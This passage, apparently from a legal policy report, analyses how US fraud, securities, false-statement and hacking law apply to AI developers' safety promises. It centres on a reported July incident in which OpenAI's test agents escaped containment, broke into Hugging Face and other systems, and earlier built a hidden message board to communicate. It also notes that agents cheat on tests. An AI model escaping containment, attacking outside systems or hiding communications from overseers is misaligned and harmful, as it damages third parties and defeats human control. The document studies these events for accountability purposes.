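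In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won public work in Philadelphia by falsely claiming that it would buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. Its work was satisfactory, so it argued that Pennsylvania had lost nothing. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the contractor had used a lie to get the state's money, and the wire fraud statute does not require that the victim end up poorer.

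*Kousisis* matters for safety claims because an untested model may work perfectly well. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million for a model after the developer falsely says that outside experts have tested it. Under *Ciminelli*, prosecutors cannot base a fraud case on the hospital's loss of accurate information, but they can still argue that the developer obtained $2 million by lying. They would have to show that the claim was material to the purchase, which the *Kousisis* opinion describes as a "demanding" requirement. As in a deception case, materiality is easier to show with a business customer such as the hospital than with an ordinary subscriber.

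A false pledge to the government, such as one meant to persuade Congress not to regulate a company, may have no victim under the wire fraud statute. The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) and *Kelly v. United States* (2020) that a government's regulatory power is not property. The July intrusion also fits wire fraud badly because, although it harmed Hugging Face, OpenAI did not use a false promise to get money from Hugging Face.

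### What companies tell investors

Investors can often make the strongest case that they paid for a safety promise. Federal securities law prohibits material false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including shares in private companies. The SEC must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or, in most courts, was reckless about it. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

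Prosecutors have already applied these laws to false claims about AI. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when call center workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

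These cases concern what a product could do rather than how safely a company built it, but they suggest that the safety statements most exposed to prosecution are factual claims a jury can check against records. Nate's automation rate, which prosecutors say was effectively zero, is one example. A fraud case outside AI also involved a checkable claim. Joseph Sanberg, co-founder of the climate-finance company Aspiration, used documents showing $250 million in available cash when the company had less than $1 million, according to the Justice Department (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Aspiration Partners Co-Founder Gets 14-Year Sentence for Fraud* (2026) reports his sentence. A jury could likewise check an AI company's statement that "an outside evaluator tested this model before release."

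Listing on a stock market subjects a company to stricter rules. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, with the SEC on 26 October. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026)) but has not listed yet. It now plans to do so in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Meanwhile, it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors, and the ordinary securities-fraud rules cover what it tells them.

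Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. If Anthropic wrongly stated in its registration statement that it had completed a safety test, it could be liable even if everyone who worked on the document believed the statement was true.

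Winning money is harder, because Section 11 damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the investor paid, or below the offering price if that was lower. In December Anthropic was trading 45% above its listing price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, so an investor who still held shares then would have had no damages to claim. Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The Tech Portal reports that existing holders can sell about 3.6 billion other shares before the main restrictions on sales expire. Once those shares mix with the 980 million from the offering, a later buyer may be unable to tell which kind they own.

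In the filing, Anthropic mostly warns investors rather than making promises to them. Of the 335 pages, 93 describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). An investor who had read this would struggle to claim later that Anthropic had promised safe models.

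A warning can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the appeals court for the western states let investors sue Google's parent company on this ground, after Google had concealed a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its models could gain access to other organizations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic had already reported publicly that its agents had done this, so investors could not easily say that it hid the fact. They could more easily make that claim about an incident it had kept secret.

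In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can also mislead investors if the company does not sincerely hold it or leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to know. A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" risks liability if its safety staff have just told management that they are not.

On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei went beyond warnings and wrote, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe. In the message, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as much more cautious in what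 it commits to, with Anthropic willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

If Anthropic later rushed out a model, an investor could quote Amodei's message, and the company's lawyers could cite the filing. The message sets no measurable standard, because Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. A fraud case would need evidence that Amodei did not mean the pledge on 19 November, or that the company later claimed to be confident when its leaders were not.

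Congress also protects listed companies from private lawsuits over many predictions and plans that carry suitable warnings. That protection excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, but it will cover much of what Anthropic says from now on. It does not cover false statements about tests the company has already run.

### Lying to officials and destroying records

Lying to the federal government can be a crime even if nobody loses money. Under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, a person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison. This applies even if the statement was voluntary and not made under oath.

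Section 1001 would therefore apply to the voluntary system for examining frontier models that Trump ordered in June. A participating company that knowingly gave officials false test results would be committing a crime. Section 1001 might also apply to the promises the Accord's signatories made on 3 December. If a signatory told the White House that it had hired an auditor when it had not, prosecutors could bring a charge, although the company might argue that a voluntary pledge falls outside any agency's jurisdiction. Even a promise can count as a false statement if the speaker does not intend to keep it, as the appeals court in New Orleans held in *United States v. Shah* (1995).

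A developer that says nothing is much safer from prosecution than one that makes false statements. Prosecutors can charge concealment under Section 1001, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact. No general federal law requires a developer to tell an agency that its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers, although some states now require incident reports. Prosecutors could charge Boeing over what its employees told the aviation regulator because the company needed that regulator's approval for its aircraft, but AI developers need no comparable approval.

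Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule defines an incident as something that endangers the company's own systems or information. If a listed developer's agents harmed only another organization, the rule might not apply, and the developer would then have to disclose the event only if another securities rule required it.

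An investigation creates a stronger duty. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers took data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, concealed the new breach from the agency and had the hackers sign agreements falsely stating they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. Since the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, their executives have faced a similar risk if they hide incidents the agency has asked about.

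The law on destroying records applies even earlier. Section 1519 of the criminal code carries up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that the person only expects. An engineer who deleted agents' logs after an intrusion to keep them from investigators could be guilty before any agency had contacted the company. But Section 1519 does not require a developer to keep logs. A company that routinely deletes them after a week to save storage, with no investigation in mind, commits no crime under this section, even though the evidence is lost.

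### Selling to the government

The False Claims Act is a civil law that covers companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A company found liable pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

A contractor can break this law without stating anything false on an invoice. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a request for payment can be misleading if it describes the goods or services but omits the contractor's failure to meet a material requirement. If an agency's contract requires an AI developer to test each model update for security flaws, and the developer skips the tests but keeps sending bills, each bill could be a false claim. The same applies to a supplier to America.gov that secretly keeps data in breach of the zero-retention policy.

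In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee brought the case. The Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, usually 15% to 30%.

For safety commitments, the most important limit is what the contract says. An agency that only subscribes to a chatbot has probably not made payment depend on the developer's containment procedures. In *Escobar*, the Court said that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Officials could make the law far more useful by writing specific testing duties into their contracts and refusing to pay when a developer ignores them.

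### How far fraud law reaches

None of these laws requires a developer to test, contain or audit a model, though a government contract may. They require a developer to be honest in both its voluntary and its mandatory statements. A company can comply by making few promises and warning extensively about risks, as Anthropic's registration statement does.

Whistleblowers are the government's best chance of detecting a breach. Evidence that a company lied, rather than just broke a promise, is usually in internal messages, and employees are often the people who can find it. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million, so an engineer at a listed developer could have a strong financial incentive to report a false safety claim.

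Fraud law rarely stops a dangerous model before it causes harm. The Justice Department can ask a court to halt an ongoing wire fraud, but it would need to show a fraud first. The SEC can issue a stop order against a misleading registration statement, which bars the company from selling shares under it. This gives the SEC some leverage over OpenAI before its listing, since SEC staff can question safety claims in the draft registration statement. But the SEC reviews the document for accuracy, so a company could satisfy it by admitting that it does not test its models.

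The criminal penalties are severe enough to worry executives, who can go to prison. A federal court can also fine a company up to twice what it gained from a crime or twice what its victims lost. A developer that raised billions of dollars by lying about safety could owe far more than it would in an FTC penalty. Criminal penalties would be less of a deterrent to a company that skipped a test without lying about it.

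The Nate case shows that prosecutors are willing to use fraud law against AI companies. Their cases so far have mostly concerned startups whose products did not work as advertised. Such cases are easier to explain to a jury than a dispute about whether a frontier developer's evaluations were adequate. A frontier developer is most likely to face charges if someone there claims to have run a test that never took place.

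## Criminal intent when an AI system acts without instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. A person who did the same would very probably have committed a federal crime. But no individual had directed the agents to do it, which Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies as the main legal difficulty. A hacking case requires a person who meant to get into a computer without permission, and there may have been no such person here.

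### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking, and it covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Most of its offenses have two parts (getting into the computer and what happens as a result), and each can require a different state of mind.

| Offense | State of mind for the access | State of mind for the result | Usual maximum prison term, first offense |
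|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | None stated | 1 year; 5 years if the motive was profit or another crime, or the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Entering a nonpublic federal computer | Intentional | No result needed | 1 year |
| Computer fraud | Knowing, with intent to defraud | The access must further the fraud and obtain something of value | 5 years |
| Sending damaging code | No access needed, but the sender must knowingly transmit the code or command | Intentional damage | 10 years if the harm is serious, such as losses of $5,000 in a year |
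| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| Other damage | Intentional | None | 1 year |

The Act also punishes stealing national-security secrets, trafficking in passwords and extortion. Those offenses have little to do with an escaped agent.

The July intrusion probably had the results that several of these offenses require, but the access element is harder to establish. The agents obtained information, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its secret keys and hire forensic specialists, according to Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*.

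Lawyers looking for a way to prosecute have focused on recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to task a very capable model with exploiting software flaws when its safeguards have been deliberately reduced and it has some connection to the internet. OpenAI might plausibly have been reckless about damage in this way, but the reckless-damage offense also requires that somebody intentionally accessed the victim's computer. Running a dangerous test is evidence of carelessness about whether agents will get into other people's computers, which is different from intending them to.

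President Trump's executive order of 2 June has the same limitation. It directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", and it mentions "employing AI agents" to take data for an unlawful purpose. This wording fits a criminal who uses an agent to hack a bank better than it fits a developer that loses control of its agent.

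### The Morris worm

The best-known precedent for a program that did more than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show how poor the security was, and he meant the worm to spread quietly without slowing anyone's machine.

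The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to block the worm by setting their computers to falsely report that they did, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. The worm made this check far more often than he expected, and it multiplied until it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers.

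Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access and not to the harm. He received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress later rewrote the damage offenses to specify the state of mind required for each, but a person who deliberately enters a computer and damages it by accident can still be guilty of at least a misdemeanor.

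Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* as a useful guide for AI because the worm caused its damage without further direction from its creator. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a car owner's CFAA claim proceed over the manufacturer's software update, which had unintended effects.

Both comparisons share a weakness, because the access in them was deliberate and only the damage was accidental. Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update to customers' cars on purpose. In July, the access itself seems to have been accidental, since OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the open internet. A closer parallel would be a student whose worm escaped from a sealed laboratory network, a case the *Morris* court did not have to decide.

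A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI's agents were hacking on its instructions, since they were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. But OpenAI wanted them to break into test targets that it had permission to attack, and intending a lawful break-in does not establish intent to commit an unlawful one.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that agents simply carry out instructions made little difference under consumer law, but it would matter a great deal for proving criminal intent. If the logs showed that someone's instructions had led to the attack on Hugging Face, prosecutors would have a much more ordinary hacking case.

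### How a company comes to intend something

A company has no mind of its own, so when employees commit a crime partly for its benefit, the law holds the company liable and attributes their intent to it. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central v. United States* (1909).

The employee does not have to be senior, and the company can be convicted even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland disobeyed his manager by threatening to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local business association. The appeals court for the western states, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, still upheld the company's conviction under antitrust law. If one engineer at a developer deliberately let AI agents attack an outside company to get better test results, a prosecutor could attribute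 that intent to the developer even if every executive had forbidden such attacks.

Criminal intent is harder to prove when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that they could add together what different employees knew, and the appeals court in Boston approved. This idea, called collective knowledge, is attractive in cases against large companies, where one team may know that agents can escape and another may be about to start a risky test. Without it, a company could protect itself by keeping its teams apart.

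Other courts have been wary of collective knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), the appeals court in Washington rejected a collective-knowledge instruction in a civil False Claims Act case, because pooling innocent employees' knowledge could make a company liable when nobody knew its claims were false. Even the Boston court looked separately for evidence that the bank had broken the law willfully. Collective knowledge would be especially weak under the CFAA, because combining what two employees knew may show that the company had all the warning signs, but not that anyone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

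The doctrine of willful blindness covers people who avoid learning a fact. The Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court took the doctrine from criminal law and set two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

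This test is hard to meet. Failing to wonder whether agents had reached the internet is not willful blindness, even if any sensible manager would have wondered. But a manager who thought they probably had, and then told the security team not to open the logs, could be willfully blind. Even so, willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and the CFAA's main access offenses require intent. When Congress passed the Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that an intentional act or result had to be the person's "conscious objective". A defendant would cite that phrase to argue that even full knowledge is not enough. A prosecutor would reply that someone who knowingly keeps an intrusion going can hardly deny intending it.

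### Can the software be the agent?

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in law it means a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as an employee. If an AI agent also counted as a legal agent, a prosecutor could attribute the software's own purpose to the developer without finding a guilty human.

In a white paper cited by Above the Law, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts should judge intent by how a system functions rather than by what it experiences. On that view, the models sought access to Hugging Face on purpose, because they looked for a way in, chose a target and used what they found there.

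Existing law suggests that an AI system cannot itself commit a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" commits the offense, and federal law defines that word to include individuals and companies, without mentioning software. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The legal proposal *Law-Following AI* describes a long-held assumption that law always addresses its commands to human beings, which capable AI agents now challenge. A judge in a criminal case would probably keep that assumption until Congress changed it, because courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

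Treating the software as an employee would also have the odd result of turning an offense that requires intent into one that requires no human fault. Under the *Hilton* rule, a developer could be guilty whenever an agent broke into a computer in the course of its task, however carefully the developer had tried to contain it. The developer might still avoid liability by arguing that the agent's conduct did not benefit the company, since cheating on a test ruins the measurement the company was paying for.

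Some critics of OpenAI dislike the idea that its models have intent for a different reason. In AI Now Institute's *what really happened when openai bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls it a "convenient framing" for the company. She thinks OpenAI neglected basic engineering and that talk of autonomous machines helps it avoid responsibility.

Federal law already covers people who use software as a tool to commit crimes. A person who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is as guilty as if he had done it. A hacker therefore can't escape liability by blaming his program, but prosecutors must still prove what a person intended.

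### The July intrusion under three assumptions

**If nobody foresaw what the AI system would do**, there is no CFAA offense. Even the misdemeanor that requires no state of mind for the damage requires intentional access, and no person intended any access. OpenAI may have been negligent, but the CFAA does not punish negligence. Anthropic may not have foreseen its incidents either. According to Cohen and colleagues, it attributed them to a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet after it had told the models they had no access.

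**Staff knew such behavior was likely.** This is the most difficult case, and much depends on what exactly they knew. An engineer who knew that agents often cheat on tests did not necessarily know that they would attack another company. If staff had expected intrusions into outside systems, a prosecutor would have good evidence of recklessness, but would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Courts sometimes treat a person as intending a result that he knows is practically certain, but knowing that a result is likely is not enough.

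Intent is harder to judge when a developer runs many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in 500 chance of escaping, and none helped another, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 91%. A developer could therefore be nearly sure that some agent would escape, even though any particular agent was very unlikely to. Courts are usually reluctant to infer intent from this kind of statistical knowledge. For example, a construction company with hundreds of sites may expect a death at one of them without intending to kill anyone.

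**Staff saw it happening and let the run continue.** Here the prosecutor can identify a person who knew about the intrusion as it happened. If an engineer watched agents copying data from Hugging Face and kept the run going because the results were interesting, a jury could conclude that the engineer intended the access from then on. The company could be guilty too, because the engineer was doing their job and acting partly for OpenAI's benefit. The most suitable charges would be obtaining information and reckless damage.

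The defense would argue that failing to shut a system down is not a crime. An English court rejected a similar argument in *Fagan v. Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), in which a driver accidentally stopped his car on a policeman's foot and then refused to move it. The court upheld his conviction for assault because he kept the car there after he knew it was on the policeman's foot. American courts need not follow that case, but a developer that keeps supplying computing power to an attack is in a comparable position. An engineer who waited ten minutes to work out what was happening would have a much better defense than one who waited until the test finished.

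### What would tell the three apart

In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib describes an earlier warning from May 2026, when someone at OpenAI noticed that agents had built a small message board to communicate with each other. The employee deleted it without raising an alarm, and testing continued. Salib mentions speculation that the employee saw only one agent posting. He also suspects that staff would have found an agent getting around its restrictions unremarkable only if they saw it happen all the time.

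If Salib is right about that, it supports a mild version of the second assumption. OpenAI's staff knew that agents got around restrictions but may not have expected them to attack outsiders. Deleting the board does not look like willful blindness, since the employee was trying, though weakly, to stop the behavior. The intrusion had not yet happened in May, so nobody could have known about it then.

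An earlier outside intrusion would be more damaging. OpenAI's models had also hacked RubyGems, an online coding service, months before the July attack, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. If OpenAI's security staff knew about that hack before they approved the July test, the company could hardly claim that an attack on another organization was unforeseeable. The hack is weak evidence of their state of mind in July if they discovered it only afterwards.

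Little public evidence supports the third assumption. According to Salib, OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face contacted it. But he also notes that the roughly 700 agents stopped suddenly and that none of the published reports explains why. Someone at OpenAI may have shut them down by accident or for an unrelated reason. If that person instead did it after seeing the attack, OpenAI knew earlier than it has said, and a prosecutor would want to know how long the person had been watching.

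Investigators could settle much of this with ordinary company records:

- the command that stopped the agents, with the name of whoever issued it and the reason given
- security alerts from 9 July, when the agents first reached the internet, and any record that an employee opened them
- incident reports and messages from May about the first message board
- the document approving the July test with reduced safeguards, and any objections to it
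- the date on which OpenAI learned about RubyGems

Outside researchers could not answer most of these questions. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood Research two days to investigate and later extended this to six, according to Frazier and colleagues, and the investigation did not cover personnel decisions. As a result, the public knows a lot about the messages the agents sent one another but very little about those sent by OpenAI's employees. On the present record, the facts probably lie between the first two assumptions, and such facts would not support a CFAA conviction.

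### Should prosecutors investigate anyway?

Skeptics of prosecution have a good case. Joe Patrice at Above the Law compares the test to a crash test in which engineers remove a car's brakes to see what happens. Developers routinely reduce safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI tried to keep this test contained. He concludes that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, though he thinks the harm needs some response. A prosecution might also lead developers to stop running such tests, which would leave everyone less informed about what the models can do.

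Prosecution could also discourage candor. Anthropic found its intrusions by reviewing its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything. If prosecutors had used that review to charge Anthropic, lawyers at other companies might advise against similar reviews.

The CFAA's history is another reason for caution. Prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with 13 felony counts for downloading academic articles in bulk. If a court interpreted "intentionally" broadly enough to convict OpenAI, that interpretation would also apply to students and security researchers.

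Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham who has investigated companies for New York's attorney general, thinks this debate starts in the wrong place. She told Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, that a prosecutor who hears about a crash investigates to find the evidence and does not wait for all of it to appear in the newspaper. She considers the evidence against the industry unusually strong for this early stage because there are actual break-ins and whistleblowers.

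The law on subpoenas supports her. A federal grand jury can demand documents without probable cause to believe that anyone committed a crime. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court repeated that a grand jury may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. A company also cannot withhold its records by claiming a right against self-incrimination. So although the public evidence is too weak to justify charging OpenAI yet, that is a poor reason not to subpoena it.

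Teachout's argument is convincing up to a point, because the unanswered questions are factual and OpenAI holds the records. But if the subpoenaed documents show only that OpenAI was careless, prosecutors will still have no CFAA case, even if they learn a lot. The threat of charges can also make an investigation less informative, because employees who fear prosecution can refuse to testify, even though the company must produce its documents.

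State officials have already taken her approach, though not necessarily with criminal charges in mind. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California followed at the start of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Delaware has also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

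### The Justice Department's position

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the nine-page memorandum adopts the skeptics' view on the central legal point, that unplanned AI behavior does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, as existing law requires.

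The department also wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. It emphasized that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular testing method or form of record-keeping. A developer therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring its recommendations.

The guidance matters more once prosecutors have some evidence of a crime and must decide whether to charge the company. Firms should then be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, which tools they use to track risks, and how management learns about incidents and responds. Prosecutors may give credit for a serious compliance program "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", especially if the company detected the problem in time to fix and report it. Permissions and instructions to "follow the law" will not be enough to show that a program works,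 because what a company tells its models can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, told its models that they had no internet access when they did.

This gives voluntary safety commitments some indirect legal weight. The memorandum refers to the Accord and to the need for rigorous internal controls, so a company that built such controls could show them to prosecutors. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise companies to record the risks of each test and who approved it, because a documented analysis can help to defeat a charge of recklessness. But the same records can help the prosecution. If a safety framework lists escape from a test environment as a danger, that is evidence that the company knew about it. If staff then ignored the framework's precautions, the company would have difficulty claiming that nobody foresaw the result.

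The guidance is unclear about a company that barely monitors its agents. Such a company gets no credit for its compliance program, but it may have no employee who knew about an intrusion, and the willful-blindness test does not cover employees who never suspected one. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone deliberately avoided finding out.

The department issued the guidance with its Super Intelligence Task Force. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss co-chair the task force, which includes members from the FBI and the criminal, civil, national security, antitrust and fraud divisions, among other offices. The task force also took over the cases and staff of an AI task force the department set up in January, according to ExecutiveGov.

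In urgent cases, such as those involving an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence, prosecutors can skip the notices that the task force may request before investigations, charges and settlements. According to the National Law Review, the founding memorandum does not appear to create a separate approval requirement, so the task force has no express veto. But notification tends to slow an investigation, and it gives defense lawyers another office to lobby besides the local prosecutor's.

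The same memorandum focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer whose agents escaped could fall into the last group, though it is not the obvious target.

As of early December 2026, federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged any developer over its agents' unplanned actions, though grand jury investigations are secret and indictments can be temporarily sealed. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, but it concerns a chatbot's alleged role in a mass shooting (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Even in that case, the law firm Jones Walker expects prosecutors to face a substantial burden in proving that OpenAI knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks.

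### Hacking law and the promise to contain a model

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits deliberately breaking into computers but does not require developers to contain their AI models, so a developer can break its promise to isolate a dangerous test without committing a CFAA offense. A victim can sue under the Act for some losses, but only if there was a violation, so the victim must still prove intent, though to a lower standard of proof.

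The government can find out about some breaches because intrusions have victims, although most of the organizations affected by Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing. It is much less likely to find out what the developer's staff knew, because that requires an informant, a voluntary disclosure or a subpoena.

Prosecutors can rarely use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) before harm occurs. It covers attempts and conspiracies, but these also require intent. An official who learned that a developer was about to run a badly isolated hacking test could not use the Act to stop it if the developer sincerely hoped the isolation would hold.

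An individual might go to prison, but a fine based on Hugging Face's losses would probably be trivial for a frontier developer. Probation would be more useful because a court can place a company on probation for up to five years after a felony conviction and require a compliance program. Prosecutors can also negotiate similar terms, with an outside monitor, in a settlement. A judge or prosecutor could then enforce what had been a voluntary promise to contain agents, but only after prosecutors had a case strong enough to make the company agree.

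Mishcon de Reya expects that the next organization in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes a similar disclosure by Meta. These incidents make recklessness easier to prove in a future case, but prosecutors would still have to show intentional access. The case most likely to reach a federal court is therefore one in which an employee saw that the agents had escaped and decided to let them continue.

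## Crimes of negligence and the personal liability of executives

Carelessness can send people to prison in some older industries, though it is not enough to convict anyone of hacking. In September 2019 a fire broke out at night on the *Conception*, a dive boat near Santa Cruz Island in California, and 34 people in the bunks below deck died. The captain, Jerry Boylan, had never trained his crew to fight a fire and had not posted the night patrol that the boat's Coast Guard certificate required. He jumped overboard without using the public address system to warn his passengers. A jury convicted him of seaman's manslaughter, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

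In *USA v. Boylan* (2026), the appeals court for the western states held that ordinary negligence is enough to convict someone of seaman's manslaughter. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position, so prosecutors did not have to show that Boylan knew a fire would start. The judges relied mainly on the statute, which has contained the word "negligence" since 1838, and added that a strict standard makes sense for captains because passengers' lives depend on them.

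Few federal crimes have such a low threshold. Involuntary manslaughter, for example, requires gross negligence, which prosecutors at Boylan's trial defined as "reckless disregard for human life". But under the Clean Water Act, a person who negligently pollutes a river or the sea can go to prison for up to a year. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the same appeals court upheld a six-month prison term for a railroad supervisor in Alaska after a contractor's worker broke an oil pipeline with a backhoe. The supervisor was at home when it happened, but he had not made sure the pipeline was protected.

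### The responsible corporate officer

Under food and drug law, a court can convict an executive who took no part in a violation and did not know about it, if the executive had the authority to prevent it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

This form of liability began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabeled or adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, who was fined $500 on each of three counts and given 60 days' probation. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter wrote that the offense covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment, even if they are unaware of doing wrong. He reasoned that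 Congress had placed the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the problem, since customers could not.

The second case concerned John Park, president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 stores. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse the following year, and some of the food there was still contaminated when they returned in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

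The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). It held that executives in the food business must prevent violations as well as correct them, a duty that requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". But the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it.

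This defense is narrow. The Court observed that even if Park could not supervise 874 stores, he could still have dealt with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. The 1970 letter also weakened his defense because it showed he had reason to doubt the subordinates he was relying on.

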